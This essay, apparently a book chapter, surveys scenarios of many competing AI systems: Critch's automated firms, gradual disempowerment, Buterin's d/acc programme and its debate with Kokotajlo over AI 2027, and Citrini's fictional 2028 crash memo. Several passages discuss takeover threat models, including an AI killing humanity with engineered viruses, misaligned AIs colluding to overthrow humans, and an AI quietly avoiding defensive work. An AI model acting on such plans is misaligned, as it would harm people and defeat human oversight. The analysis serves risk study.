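The calculation also counts one bad decision as failure, although companies often survive bad decisions by reversing them. If people or other AI systems catch and reverse 99 out of every 100 errors, about one of the million decisions does lasting harm, and the chance that none does is about 37%. If they miss only one error in 10,000, the chance is about 99%. The check-ins that Critch's boards give up are one way of catching errors, so his number is a good reason to keep them, but it is not evidence about whether boards will abandon them.

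Competition is a reason to expect that small errors won't cancel out, as random ones could, because firms that err towards speed gain on those that err towards caution. Critch allowed that a nearly aligned system might correct itself to better match what people want, but he doubted that this would happen reliably.

### Gradual disempowerment

Christiano's question was about shareholders, but most people own few shares. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extended the argument from firms to whole societies. They say that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot function without people. This second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

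Most consumers have money to spend because somebody needs their work. American workers have received about 60% of the country's output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. If AI does the work more cheaply, most people lose their income and, with it, their influence over what companies make. Firms that insist on human approval for each decision lose to firms that don't, and young people stop learning skills that they expect AI to take over. In the milder version, people stay rich through shares or state payments, while an ever larger part of the economy serves purposes that have nothing to do with them. In the worse version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and some can't afford necessities even though the economy is booming.

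The paper treats culture as an evolutionary process in which ideas compete to spread. Until now, ideas have needed human minds to carry them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems can now produce and pass on ideas, so an idea could spread without benefiting its human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models then took on the same character after a few lines of prompting.

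States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that depends on taxing its citizens' work has a reason to educate them and listen to them, while governments that live on oil revenue often listen less. Soldiers and police can also refuse orders, and a government that mistreats their families risks a coup. If AI companies pay most of the taxes and machines do the policing, a government loses both of these reasons to treat its citizens well. Elections might continue, but politicians might rely on AI systems to draft and interpret laws and to advise on which to pass.

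The paper's most original argument is that using one of these systems to rescue the others may fail. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income. This solves poverty, but the state no longer depends on its citizens' taxes, and the citizens depend on the state for their income. Protecting them from manipulative AI content would give the same state power over what they read and watch. Giving voters more direct power over the state would leave politics more exposed to a culture that AI increasingly shapes. Companies that profit from automation would lobby governments and advertise to the public, as tobacco companies did for decades, and use what they gained to earn more.

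Kulveit and colleagues say that societies can drift out of human control even if no AI system plots against anyone and each does the job it was given. Christiano could reply, as he did to Critch, that a system that follows its instructions while harming its user is not aligned. But even if AI were perfectly loyal to its owners, people without shares or useful work would have little bargaining power. Owners may lose power too. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which had most of the wealth at the start of the industrial revolution but lost its power to entrepreneurs.

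Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of important decisions, and giving people AI representatives to argue for their interests. They describe limits on AI mainly as stopgaps, since countries that adopted them could fall behind, and say that nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan. Optimists hope that d/acc and similar programmes can keep power spread out.

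### Would people really put up so little resistance?

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a catalogue of AI dangers published soon after *Gradual Disempowerment*, has a category called "gradual loss of control". It describes this loss as unintentional and involving many agents, with no single defining event, yet its definition ends with a critical event that triggers the catastrophe. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a similar process, in which manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption weaken society until some shock makes it collapse. In both accounts the last event is sudden, but many different shocks could trigger the catastrophe.

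Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that makes things worse. In his view, they treat society as a set of connected systems and leave out organised groups that fight over its direction, so in their accounts society slides into disaster with hardly any opposition. He cites Roland, a historian of military technology, who compares an invention to an open door that people still have to decide to walk through. Jedlička expects movements for and against AI, countries that adopt it at different speeds, and trends that stop or reverse.

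Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and stop the process, and they explain why people might fail. For example, they argue that an automated police force could predict and prevent protests. But they offer little evidence about how often resistance succeeds, and in their account the pressures almost always overcome it.

Jedlička's objection also casts doubt on the idea that there will be no decisive moment. He says that people act on what they believe, as when customers who fear a bank will fail all withdraw their money and cause it to fail. The mere expectation of very powerful AI could therefore cause an abrupt social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity". This would be a decisive moment even though no leading laboratory caused it.

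### Evidence that could separate the two views

Many commonly discussed measures would not help to decide between Christiano and Critch. A falling share of income for workers, for example, is compatible with both views. Rising wages would not be reassuring either, because in a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, AI gradually takes over every task and wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. They propose tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money those systems spend without supervision. Forecasters could turn these measures into dated questions, but the answers would show only whether oversight was disappearing, while Christiano and Critch disagree about why it would disappear and whether that would be fatal.

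Comparing industries that use the same AI models but face different amounts of competition would be more useful. If Critch is right, we should expect firms in the most competitive industries to give up oversight first, even when their AI systems have behaved well, and their managers to say they would restore it if their rivals did. We should also expect firms to support an industry-wide rule requiring check-ins. If Christiano is right, owners of well-aligned systems should still be able to stop them and withdraw money, however fierce the competition. Most serious harm should come from systems that deceive or disobey the people they work for, and replacing those systems should help more than regulating the market.

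Researchers could also simulate markets in which every AI manager has passed strict tests of loyalty to its simulated owner, and compare them with markets in which some managers have failed. They could vary the number of competitors and how long each check-in takes, then measure how much the owners can still withdraw at the end. If owners lost control only when some managers had failed the tests, that would favour Christiano's view. If they also lost control when every manager had passed, and lost it sooner as competition increased, Critch would have the example that Christiano asked him for.

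## Optimistic futures of many AI systems

Optimists about a world of many AI systems can accept that competition can push people aside. Buterin wrote in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that societies whose humans insist on staying in control would lose out to societies whose humans do not. He still thinks a world of many powers can go well, because people can choose to develop technologies that mostly help defence before those that mostly help attack. He calls this programme d/acc. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential, and the "acc" comes from effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants to speed up technology in general.

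### Why defence and freedom go together

One of Buterin's main examples is Switzerland, which leaves much power to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum. He credits its survival partly to clever politics and partly to mountains that make it hard to invade. Where attack is easy, he expects people to fight until the strongest rules, or to accept a protector who never leaves. Defensive technology could give flat countries protection similar to that of mountains. A few historical cases are weak evidence, and Buterin notes that distance from a central power also lets local strongmen oppress people. But his argument only requires that free government is easier to keep when conquest is difficult.

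Buterin found another reason while advising an online scheme for funding public projects. Under quadratic funding, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If one person gives $100, the project gets $100, but if a hundred people give $1 each, it gets $10,000, and a sponsor pays the difference. The method rewards broad support but gives nobody a way to object, so a completely neutral version would fund both sides of a war. Buterin proposed letting donors pay to reduce a project's funding, and many participants hated the idea. He concluded that decentralised groups are much better at supporting things than at punishing them, which is why even democratic organisations often leave punishment to a small board. Better defences reduce the need for punishment. For example, if computers are secure, governments have less reason to spy on people to catch hackers.

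In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin explained the programme by considering what would happen if each part were dropped. If people spread technology without favouring defence, everyone is exposed to catastrophe, or to someone who offers protection and then stays in charge. If they favour defence but put it under central control, they have no remedy when the central authority is itself the danger. Buterin's example is the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. If they give up growth, they lose its benefits and fall behind anyone who secretly cheats.

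| Kind of defence | What it protects against | An example from Buterin |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | War, disaster and broken supply chains | Starlink's satellite internet, which has kept Ukraine connected |
| Biological | Natural and engineered diseases | Air filters, ultraviolet lamps and cheap tests |
| Cyber | Attacks in which people can easily agree who the attacker is | A cryptographic proof that someone is a citizen, which doesn't reveal which citizen |
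| Information | Deception, where people disagree about who is attacking | Community Notes, which adds readers' corrections to social media posts |

Starlink also illustrates a tension in the programme, since it is a strong defence that one company controls.

Community Notes displays the notes that readers across the political spectrum find helpful, and aims to avoid giving anyone the job of deciding what is true. Suppose 95 left-wing readers and 35 right-wing readers approve note A, while 60 of each approve note B. Note A wins a simple vote by 130 to 120. A rule that counts only the side with fewer approvals, a simplification of the real method, chooses note B by 60 to 35.

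### An epidemic that comes to nothing

Buterin's picture of success is set in 2042. Someone with an immune condition reads about a new virus, and prediction markets give a 60% chance of at least 10,000 cases. Scientists sequenced the virus the day before, and a software update already lets pocket air testers detect it. Instructions for making a vaccine in any modern medical facility should follow within weeks. Most people do nothing, because filters and ventilation already clean the air they breathe. That person's AI assistant, which runs on their own device, recommends only the safest restaurants. Two months later the epidemic is over. About 60% of people wore a mask when their tester beeped and stayed at home when they tested positive, which stopped a disease that could have been five times worse than Covid.

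Whether this would work depends on how many people each infected person infects. Suppose the number is six without any defences, and air filters reduce it fourfold, to 1.5. If 60% of people then follow the rules perfectly and infect nobody, the number falls to 0.6 and the epidemic dies out. If their precautions only halve what they pass on, the number is 1.05 and cases keep growing slowly. The filters account for most of the reduction in both cases, but slightly more effective precautions would end the epidemic in the second.

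### If there is little time

Buterin found one criticism of his 2023 essay especially convincing. AI safety researchers told him that his plan would be fine if strong AI were fifty years away, but that it might be three years away, with superintelligence three years later. In that case, people would also have to slow down the dangerous work. He responded with two measures, which he called stopgaps.

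One of Buterin's proposals is legal liability. He would mainly hold users responsible for harm, because they decide what an AI does, but he would include the companies that build and run AI systems too, since users may be poor or anonymous. He also suggests holding the owners of equipment liable if an AI hijacks it to do catastrophic damage. Every laboratory and data centre would then have a financial reason to improve its security.

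The other is a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would run only if they received signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so nobody could exempt a favoured army. Buterin thinks a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do now, so a pause would only give people time to build defences. The proposal also fits awkwardly with the rest of d/acc, because any one of the three bodies could shut down the world's AI industry by refusing to sign.

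### Buterin's reply to *AI 2027*

In July 2025 Buterin applied his argument to the race ending of *AI 2027*, in which a single AI kills humanity with biological weapons. He expects powerful AI to arrive later than it does in the scenario, but he set that aside. He objected that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. Yet the scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argued that if the world's best AI can turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, the second-best AI can put filters and sensors in people's buildings.

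Buterin then considered how an AI might attack. Against engineered diseases, he estimated that cleaner air could reduce transmission fourfold, telling people immediately that they are infected could reduce it threefold, and a modest improvement in immunity could reduce it by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give an 18-fold reduction. One person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so an 18-fold reduction would bring that number to one or below. But Buterin gave a range of 10 to 20, and measles would still spread after a tenfold reduction. The multiplication also assumes that each measure works equally well when the others are in place. His point about detection is stronger. If people constantly sequence the viruses around them, a weapon can't easily infect almost everyone unnoticed, as it does in the scenario.

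Buterin thinks a good chance of partial failure would be enough to deter an AI that already holds a powerful position and has a lot to lose. He doesn't claim that people would come through such a war unharmed.

These defences fail if the AI can hack them, but Buterin thinks computer security will eventually favour the defender. An attacker who alone has a superhuman bug-finder would find many flaws, but once everyone has such tools, developers can remove the flaws before they release a program. The defences also fail if the AI persuades people that they don't need any. Buterin's remedy is a less centralised media system and personal AI that is loyal to its user, so that a person facing a superhuman persuader has a slightly weaker AI to analyse the persuader's claims. If everything happens within one election cycle, as in *AI 2027*, it might be enough for politicians, officials and key programmers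 to have this help. For the defences to work, local authorities, or AI systems that the leading AI doesn't control, must also run physical security. Buterin thinks this could go either way, depending on choices people make in the next few years.

If he is right, efforts to build one well-behaved AI and help it win the race may make people less safe, because nobody could resist it if it turned out to be misaligned. He also thinks opposing open-source AI becomes riskier, since defence is least realistic when one actor is far ahead. He favours defences that protect potential victims ("armor the sheep") over those that hunt down attackers, which he thinks tend to require a dominant power that watches everyone.

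### Who would build the defences?

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, reposted the essay and answered it point by point. He agreed that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one his team described, that opposing open source carries risks, and that there are alternatives to a single AI hegemon. He also accepted that a friendly AI company of similar strength could stop any particular attack. His main objection was that no such company exists in the race ending. Nobody in that story works out how to make AI loyal to anyone, so there is no loyal assistant to detect manipulation and no trustworthy developer to design the filters. He imagines the leading firms buying, joining or crushing their rivals during 2028, so the deal between the American and Chinese systems excludes everyone else.

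Kokotajlo fears that defenders six months behind would lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of one another and at least one had trustworthy AI, but he expects that making AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months. He also points out that protecting infrastructure would not be enough. If France protected its power grid from hackers, it would still face robot armies built by the world's two largest economies.

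The researcher Tom Davidson was more optimistic. He argued that factories, robots and weapons take years to build, so a six-month lag might not be fatal. He saw this as a reason not to merge every project into one, since one company that solved alignment could protect everybody. He also suggested a way to catch an AI that avoids working on defences. The company could ask the AI for its 50 most promising defensive projects, ask human experts for theirs, and investigate any good idea that the AI left out. Kokotajlo doubted that this would produce a consensus. He compared the company's staff to today's public, which would like OpenAI to limit its own power but can't agree on whether its failure to adopt particular reforms is sinister.

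Buterin's argument shows that one AI becoming extremely capable isn't enough for a takeover to follow, though Kokotajlo's answer shows that it could still follow if nobody else has a trustworthy AI that is nearly as capable. They disagree mostly about how far ahead of everyone else the leader will be, a question Hanson and Yudkowsky also debated. Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of the scenario, running to about 2035, and predicted that Buterin would struggle to explain who builds the defences and when.

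### Two pathways to 2035

Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways*, by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers, is the most developed attempt to write optimistic scenarios of this kind. It presents two scenarios to 2035 that are meant to be both desirable and realistic. Petrini and Erkers developed them through expert interviews and several rounds of feedback. Each scenario lists thirteen contributors, who do not necessarily endorse it.

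In the Tool AI scenario, developers build advanced systems that people can control, often for narrow purposes, and avoid making them too general or too independent. People get many of the benefits they hoped for from AGI and still decide how to use them. In the d/acc scenario, communities coordinate from the bottom up, use systems that protect privacy, and design for resilience from the start. The Tool AI scenario relies on limiting the systems themselves for safety, while the d/acc scenario relies on spreading them widely and trying to make attacks on other people unprofitable.

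Neither scenario builds to a climax. Petrini and Erkers describe timelines, tensions, and milestones that forecasters can predict on the website Metaculus. They also describe the conditions that would have to hold for each future to happen, so a reader can ask which condition is missing today. That question is more useful for policy than asking who wins. But a future that is plausible if its conditions hold may still be unlikely, because the conditions themselves may be unlikely. The interviews can't show how likely they are, because people who know the technology well enough to contribute also want it to succeed. Buterin contributed to the d/acc scenario, as did Soham Sankaran of PopVax, a vaccine developer that Buterin gives as an example of the work his biodefence fund supports.

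The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025) covers the trade-off between safety and speed and the possibility of combining the tool AI and d/acc pathways. The two could complement each other. A world of tools needs a way to stop people from building agents, or to survive the agents they build, and defensive technology would help with survival. A d/acc world spreads capabilities quickly, including to people who want to do harm, and narrow tools, such as those that design vaccines, are safer to spread than general agents.

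### Slow adoption and cooperation across differences

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are hopeful for another reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in control. They distinguish inventing an AI method, building products with it, and getting organisations to change how they work, and they expect the last step to be slow. Factory owners, for example, gained little when they replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, after they rearranged their factories around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect even slower change where mistakes can kill people, and they think more and more human work will consist of supervising AI.

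Like Buterin, Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient than restrict powerful AI to a few companies, which they think creates single points of failure. They point out that a model can't distinguish a persuasive email meant for marketing from one meant for fraud, so email services and browsers are better places to stop fraud. But Buterin grants in his reply to *AI 2027* that an AI might soon be able to attack everyone, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect. Their argument is about how AI is used, so high test scores can't refute it. It would be seriously weakened if hospitals, courts and armies handed important decisions to AI within a few years.

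Narayanan and Kapoor later wrote a list of shared views with members of the *AI 2027* team for the magazine *Asterisk*. Both sides agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until much more general and capable systems exist, and that such systems would not be normal if they arrived and spread in the near future. Much of their dispute is therefore about timing.

The economist Glen Weyl, another contributor to the d/acc scenario, is more interested in how people cooperate. In *Plurality*, a book he wrote with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and many others, he argues that technology should help people work together across their differences. One example is Pol.is, a tool that finds statements on which opposing groups agree. Weyl contrasts this approach with handing decisions to AI experts, and with the libertarian hope that individuals can manage without shared institutions.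 Drexler argued that abundance would make rival powers more willing to share, and Weyl adds methods they could use to decide what to share and how. These methods are less useful against an actor that gains by refusing to take part.

### Is attack cheaper than defence?

Biology is the hardest case for d/acc. Buterin himself wrote in 2023 that someone could design a genetic sequence, send it to a laboratory and receive the product within five days, and that a person who released an engineered virus might never be identified. Defenders have to protect billions of people from an attacker who needs to succeed only once. Viliam, a commenter on Kokotajlo's post, wrote that a superintelligence could design a virus that the filters miss and poison the water at the same time.

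Buterin replies that many defences don't depend on knowing who the attacker is or which virus is coming. Cleaner air also reduces ordinary illness, so people have a reason to pay for it even if no attack ever happens. This is a good argument for installing filters, but it doesn't show that they would stop a weapon designed to get past them. Kokotajlo thinks that with AI, attack generally beats defence. He compares the problem to murder, which societies prevent mainly by catching murderers, since they can't put everyone in body armour. He would prefer international rules that keep the most powerful AI systems trustworthy.

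Yudkowsky doubts that people would build the defences in time even if they could. He asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced delusions before they appeared, and noted that even Covid had not led to massive investment in rapid defences. Buterin agrees that defence doesn't happen automatically, but argues that coordinated effort has worked before. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it. They did so after the damage had begun, however, which would be too late if an attack killed everyone.

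Defences that anyone can copy are also hard to sell, and in 2025 the leading projects in most d/acc fields were proprietary. Buterin has proposed several methods for funding open projects. In the newest, "deep funding", a jury compares pairs of projects, and competing AI models extend its judgements to thousands of others.

### Would many AIs stay many, and stay apart?

Buterin also doubts that a balance among many AIs would last on its own. He works on Ethereum, whose developers try to keep power spread out by preventing any one program from running most of the network. The share of the most popular program, Prysm, fell from above 70% to below 45%, but only because people worked to reduce it. With AI, he fears that the strongest system could improve itself and get far ahead of the others, and that nothing could restore the balance once AIs were more powerful than humans.

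How quickly a leading AI pulls ahead of a rival depends on how each system's growth depends on its current level. Suppose the leader starts at 1 and the rival at 0.9. If each grows in proportion to its level (dy/dt = y), the rival stays at 90% of the leader's level. If better AI also makes research more productive, so that each grows with the square of its level (dy/dt = y²), the rival is only at 4.7 when the leader reaches 10, and at 8.3 when the leader reaches 100. The possibility of such a widening gap strengthens Buterin's case for sharing improvements widely.

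Even if many AIs survive, they may not differ much. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, objected that hundreds of companies would still train their systems with similar methods and data, and that text written by one AI can make another behave like it. The defenders could then all miss the same attack, like the critics with identical blind spots that Drexler describes. Public AI projects and locally run models, which Buterin supports, would help only if their developers trained them independently.

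The researcher Lukas Finnveden warned that if several superintelligent AIs are misaligned and none is trustworthy, they could join forces to overthrow humanity and divide the world's future resources. Another reader suggested that one of them might do better by changing sides. Three conspirators would each get a third of the resources, while humans could offer one of them, say, 80% for defeating the other two. If that AI values resources in proportion to their amount, it should accept as long as its chance of receiving the human offer is at least 42% of its chance of receiving its share from the conspiracy (0.333/0.8). Davidson added that humans can make promises through legal institutions, while AIs plotting to break the law have less reason to trust one another.

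Finnveden thought that humans were unlikely to offer so much, and that very capable AIs could make accusations too complicated for people to judge. Thane Ruthenis, another LessWrong writer, argued that people couldn't enforce any deal with a superintelligence, or trust any tool it gave them to check its behaviour. Bargaining therefore looks most useful while AIs are only somewhat more capable than the people they deal with, and people would need to establish the necessary laws and trust before then.

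A stable balance would not stop competition from eroding human control, as it does in the stories of automated firms. Buterin worries that people in a peaceful world of superintelligent AIs could end up as pets. He wants developers to build tools that people steer continuously, such as drawing programs in which the artist and the AI take turns. Later, brain–computer interfaces could shorten the exchange between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds, and eventually people might upload their minds. In *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026), a conversation about how his views have changed, he returns to this theme and discusses "sanctuary technology", which provides safety and coordination without taking away people's freedom.

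A closer link between people and machines would keep people involved but might not keep them in charge. Firms would have the same reason to consult their slower human partners less often as the boards in Critch's scenario had to hold fewer meetings. Buterin accepts that no group of people using tools by hand could compete with a superintelligence, which is why he wants people to merge with their machines. That would work only if merged minds performed about as well as machines working alone, or if enough people agreed not to let machines work alone.

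## Stories whose subjects are markets, institutions and statistics

When a person or a company decides the outcome, a writer can order the story by following their decisions. Hanson's clans, Critch's firms and Buterin's epidemic have no such decision-maker, so these stories need another way to order events. A useful example is *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a piece of financial fiction that the investment research firm Citrini (2026) published on 22 February 2026. Its co-author, Alap Shah, had asked what would happen if optimists about AI turned out to be right and this was bad for the economy.

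The piece is written as a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028. US unemployment has just reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is 38% below its October 2026 high. The rest of the memo explains how this happened over the previous two years. Citrini says in the preface that the piece is a scenario, not a prediction.

### A loop of layoffs

In the memo, AI tools for writing software improve sharply in late 2025. By the summer of 2026 a large company can credibly threaten to build its own version of a program it rents, and one purchasing manager uses the threat to get a 30% discount. Software companies also charge for each employee who uses their product, so clients that cut 15% of their staff cancel 15% of their licences. In October 2026 ServiceNow, a real company that sells software for managing office work, reports slower growth, cuts 15% of its own staff and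 spends the savings on AI. The firms most threatened by AI adopt it fastest because they have no alternative, whereas firms threatened by earlier technologies often resisted them and declined slowly.

The same thing then happens throughout the economy. Companies replace staff with AI, and the people who lose their jobs spend less. Companies that sell to those people lose sales, and they protect their profits by replacing more staff. Meanwhile AI keeps getting better and cheaper. Citrini calls this a feedback loop with "no natural brake".

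Companies with falling sales usually invest less, but Citrini argues that they can still spend more on AI by spending less on employees. It gives the example of a company that spent $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. The company's AI budget has quadrupled, while its total costs have fallen from $105 million to $90 million.

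The effect on spending is large because the people losing their jobs are well paid. Citrini estimates that the top tenth of earners account for more than half of US consumer spending and that a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts non-essential spending by 3–4%. Spending falls two or three quarters after the job losses because people live on their savings first. A product manager who earned $180,000 becomes an Uber driver earning $45,000, and competition from many others like her lowers pay for people already doing such work.

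### From software to mortgages

Private credit, or loans made by investment funds instead of banks, turns the memo's bad recession into a financial crisis. Many of these funds have lent to software companies on the assumption that customers will keep renewing their subscriptions. In the memo, Zendesk, which sells customer service software, breaks the terms of a $5 billion loan in September 2027, and lenders value it at 58 cents on the dollar.

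Everyone expects the funds to cope, because their investors can't suddenly withdraw money as bank depositors can. But the managers of the largest funds have bought life insurance companies and put policyholders' savings into the same loans. State regulators now require the insurers to hold more capital against those loans. The insurers must raise money or sell assets when hardly anyone is buying, and markets crash in November 2027.

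The last link is the $13 trillion Americans owe on their homes. Lenders assume a borrower will earn roughly the same income for thirty years. Suppose the product manager pays $4,500 a month on her mortgage, an invented figure that is 30% of her old salary and 120% of her new one. She was a safe borrower when she signed, unlike many in 2008. By June 2028, San Francisco house prices have fallen 11% in a year, but late payments across the country are still far below their 2008 level.

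The memo follows the financial damage from one group to the next, so its dates overlap. Citrini describes how AI shopping assistants undercut middlemen in early 2027, goes back to the job market of 2026, and then moves forward again to the loans. Software companies come first because their customers can replace them most easily, then the businesses that depend on office workers' habits and wages, then those who lent to both, and finally the government, whose tax revenue depends mostly on people's pay.

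### Sentences without a hero

The grammatical subjects of the first two sentences in Citrini's memo are the unemployment rate and the market. A little later the memo reads, "Margins expanded, earnings beat, stocks rallied." Later subjects include job openings, bond yields, the rupee, loans and tax receipts. The memo describes the loop in a short paragraph that begins and ends with the same sentence, "AI got better and cheaper".

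People appear mostly as examples. The purchasing manager and the product manager are unnamed, and neither changes the course of events. The chairman of the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, is named and has a memorable phrase about the economy, but none of his decisions matter to the story. OpenAI and Anthropic are suppliers and later the targets of a three-week blockade by protesters, but nobody at either company makes a choice that the plot depends on.

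Invented news headlines take the place of a novel's scenes. Most of them contain figures, such as 487,000 new claims for unemployment benefit, and Citrini credits each headline to a real source such as Bloomberg or the Department of Labor. The figures suit the argument, in which each company's decision is reasonable but the total effect is disastrous, because people can see that total only in statistics. Sentences with statistics as their subjects can also hide choices. "Labor costs vanished" sounds like a natural event, although managers dismissed people and politicians failed to agree on help for them.

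### Is the crash a climax?

The November 2027 crash looks like a climax. It follows a series of larger and larger defaults, it happens within one month, and the central bank holds an emergency meeting. Until then, people think they are in an ordinary downturn. Citrini also theorises that losses don't cause a crisis until people recognise them. If that is right, the crash turns the losses into a crisis by making everyone see them.

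But Citrini mentions the crash near the beginning and says it only accelerated loops already at work. The recession had started by the second quarter of 2027, and the layoffs would have continued without the crash. Other moments could also count as the turning point. Citrini calls a Mastercard earnings report in April 2027 "the point of no return" because it shows that AI assistants have begun to avoid card fees, and says the jobless figure a few months later "broke the illusion".

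The crash is best understood as the climax of the financial story and a stage in the economic one. It is not a decisive moment, because the outcome is still open seven months later. The mortgage market could still fail, and Congress is arguing over payments to displaced workers. Citrini ends by reminding readers that the actual date is February 2026 and none of the loops have begun.

### Other ways to do without a turning point

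Writers of such futures have found several other devices, and each has a cost.

| Device | Example | What replaces the turning point | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic-by-topic description of a settled period | Hanson's *The Age of Em* | A resting level, with wages already close to the cost of hardware | How the society came about |
| One story retold with the actors changed | Critch's production web | A competitive loop that leads back to the same ending | Dates, and a version in which competition is weaker |
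| Several systems described side by side | *Gradual Disempowerment* | Ratios that drift, such as workers' share of income | A way to tell when it is too late |
| Milestones with conditions | Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* | Conditions that must go on holding | A sense of how likely the conditions are |
| A scene from ordinary life | Buterin's epidemic of 2042 | A threshold: each patient infects fewer than one other person, so the outbreak ends | Who built the defences, and when |
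| A document from the future | Citrini's memo | A feedback loop, visible in one published figure after another | The paths not taken, and a clear line between real and invented facts |

The memo's story gains momentum from being told in hindsight. Its narrator already knows which events of 2026 mattered and can leave out all the evidence that pointed the other way, which someone forecasting from 2026 would have to give some weight. The narrator can also write "Everyone remembers what happened after the downgrade", as though the reader had been there.

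The device works equally well for the opposite conclusion. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom* (Bloch, 2026) has the same date, the same form and even one of the same headings, but unemployment is 3.1%. Bloch argues that the gloomy version depends on assumptions that have failed whenever they were tested over the past two centuries. A reader who has only one of the two memos could easily mistake a smooth story for evidence.

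### The Monday after

Citrini published the memo on a Sunday. On Monday the S&P 500 fell 1.04%, and several companies in the memo fell much further, with DoorDash down 6.60%, Mastercard 5.77% and American Express 7.20%. These figures come from a commenter on a LessWrong post that shares the memo's title, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*. Another commenter there said that *Barron's* was already reporting a "Citrini selloff" and that the *Wall Street Journal* blamed the memo directly. According to Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026), the week's dip may have been the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

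The memo seems to have been partly responsible for that day's 800-point fall in the Dow Jones index, but tariffs are an obvious rival explanation. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman writes that the memo "may have played a role". He also points out that the Supreme Court had just struck down most of President Trump's tariffs, that Trump had responded with new ones, and that investors feared an attack on Iran. All this was fresh when markets opened, so we can't tell from the timing how much each contributed.

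The pattern of losses is more informative, because it is hard to see why tariffs would hurt a food delivery app and two card companies five or six percentage points more than the average firm, while the memo gives a reason for each. Still, the commenter listed companies that had fallen, and Citrini had named dozens. IBM also fell by about 13% that day, according to Hybrid Horizons' *The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend* (2026), although the memo doesn't mention the company. Investors had already been selling software shares for weeks. On 11 February Citrini had written that for many of these companies "the threat of a threat was enough".

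Share prices can fall this much without anyone believing the story. Suppose a share would be worthless in Citrini's future and worth $100 otherwise. An investor who gives that future a 5% chance should pay $95 for the share, and one who raises that estimate to 10% should pay $90, about 5% less. A small change of opinion about the firms in the memo could therefore explain most of their extra losses. Investors might also sell without changing their own opinion, because they expect others to sell.

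### Does the loop have a brake?

Two days after the memo, Frank Flight (2026) answered it for Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, in *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*. He noted that unemployment was 4.28% and that job ads for software engineers had risen 11% in a year. He also mocked the idea that anyone could foresee job destruction years ahead when economists struggle to predict payrolls two months ahead.

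Rising demand for engineers counts only somewhat against Citrini's memo, which dates the first layoffs to early 2026 but does not have job openings collapse until autumn. Flight's arguments about the mechanism are more damaging. The crucial one, as reported in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026), is that owners will invest the money saved on wages, spend it or pay it in tax, and that lower prices will leave other consumers with more to spend.

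When the company cuts its payroll from $100 million to $70 million, its workers lose $30 million. Its AI suppliers gain $15 million, and its owners keep the other $15 million if sales hold up. The effect on total spending depends on how much of that money the suppliers and owners spend. If workers would have spent 90% of it and the new recipients spend 50%, total spending falls by $12 million. It would not fall at all if the recipients also spent 90%, and it would fall by $27 million if they spent nothing. Citrini's "Ghost GDP", meaning output that never reaches ordinary consumers, requires the recipients to spend close to nothing. Yet in the memo technology companies are spending $150–200 billion a quarter on data centres, which also counts towards total spending.

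Even a real fall in spending need not start a spiral. In the middle case, each dollar cut from payroll reduces spending by 40 cents. If companies respond to lost sales by cutting payroll by half as much, the next round of payroll cuts is 20 cents, the one after is 4 cents, and the cuts die out at a total of $1.25. The memo's crisis continues because AI improves every quarter whether or not anyone is spending, so companies keep making new layoffs that lost sales didn't cause.

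So a brake would have to act on AI itself. Flight expects adoption to start slowly, speed up and then level off, as with earlier technologies. He also argues that replacing office workers on this scale would take vastly more computing power, which would raise its price until people were cheaper for some tasks. In the memo, an AI agent does the $180,000 product manager's job for $200 a month, so the price would have to rise 75-fold to match her pay. If $200 is realistic, this brake is a long way off, but the price might rise once every company wanted an agent.

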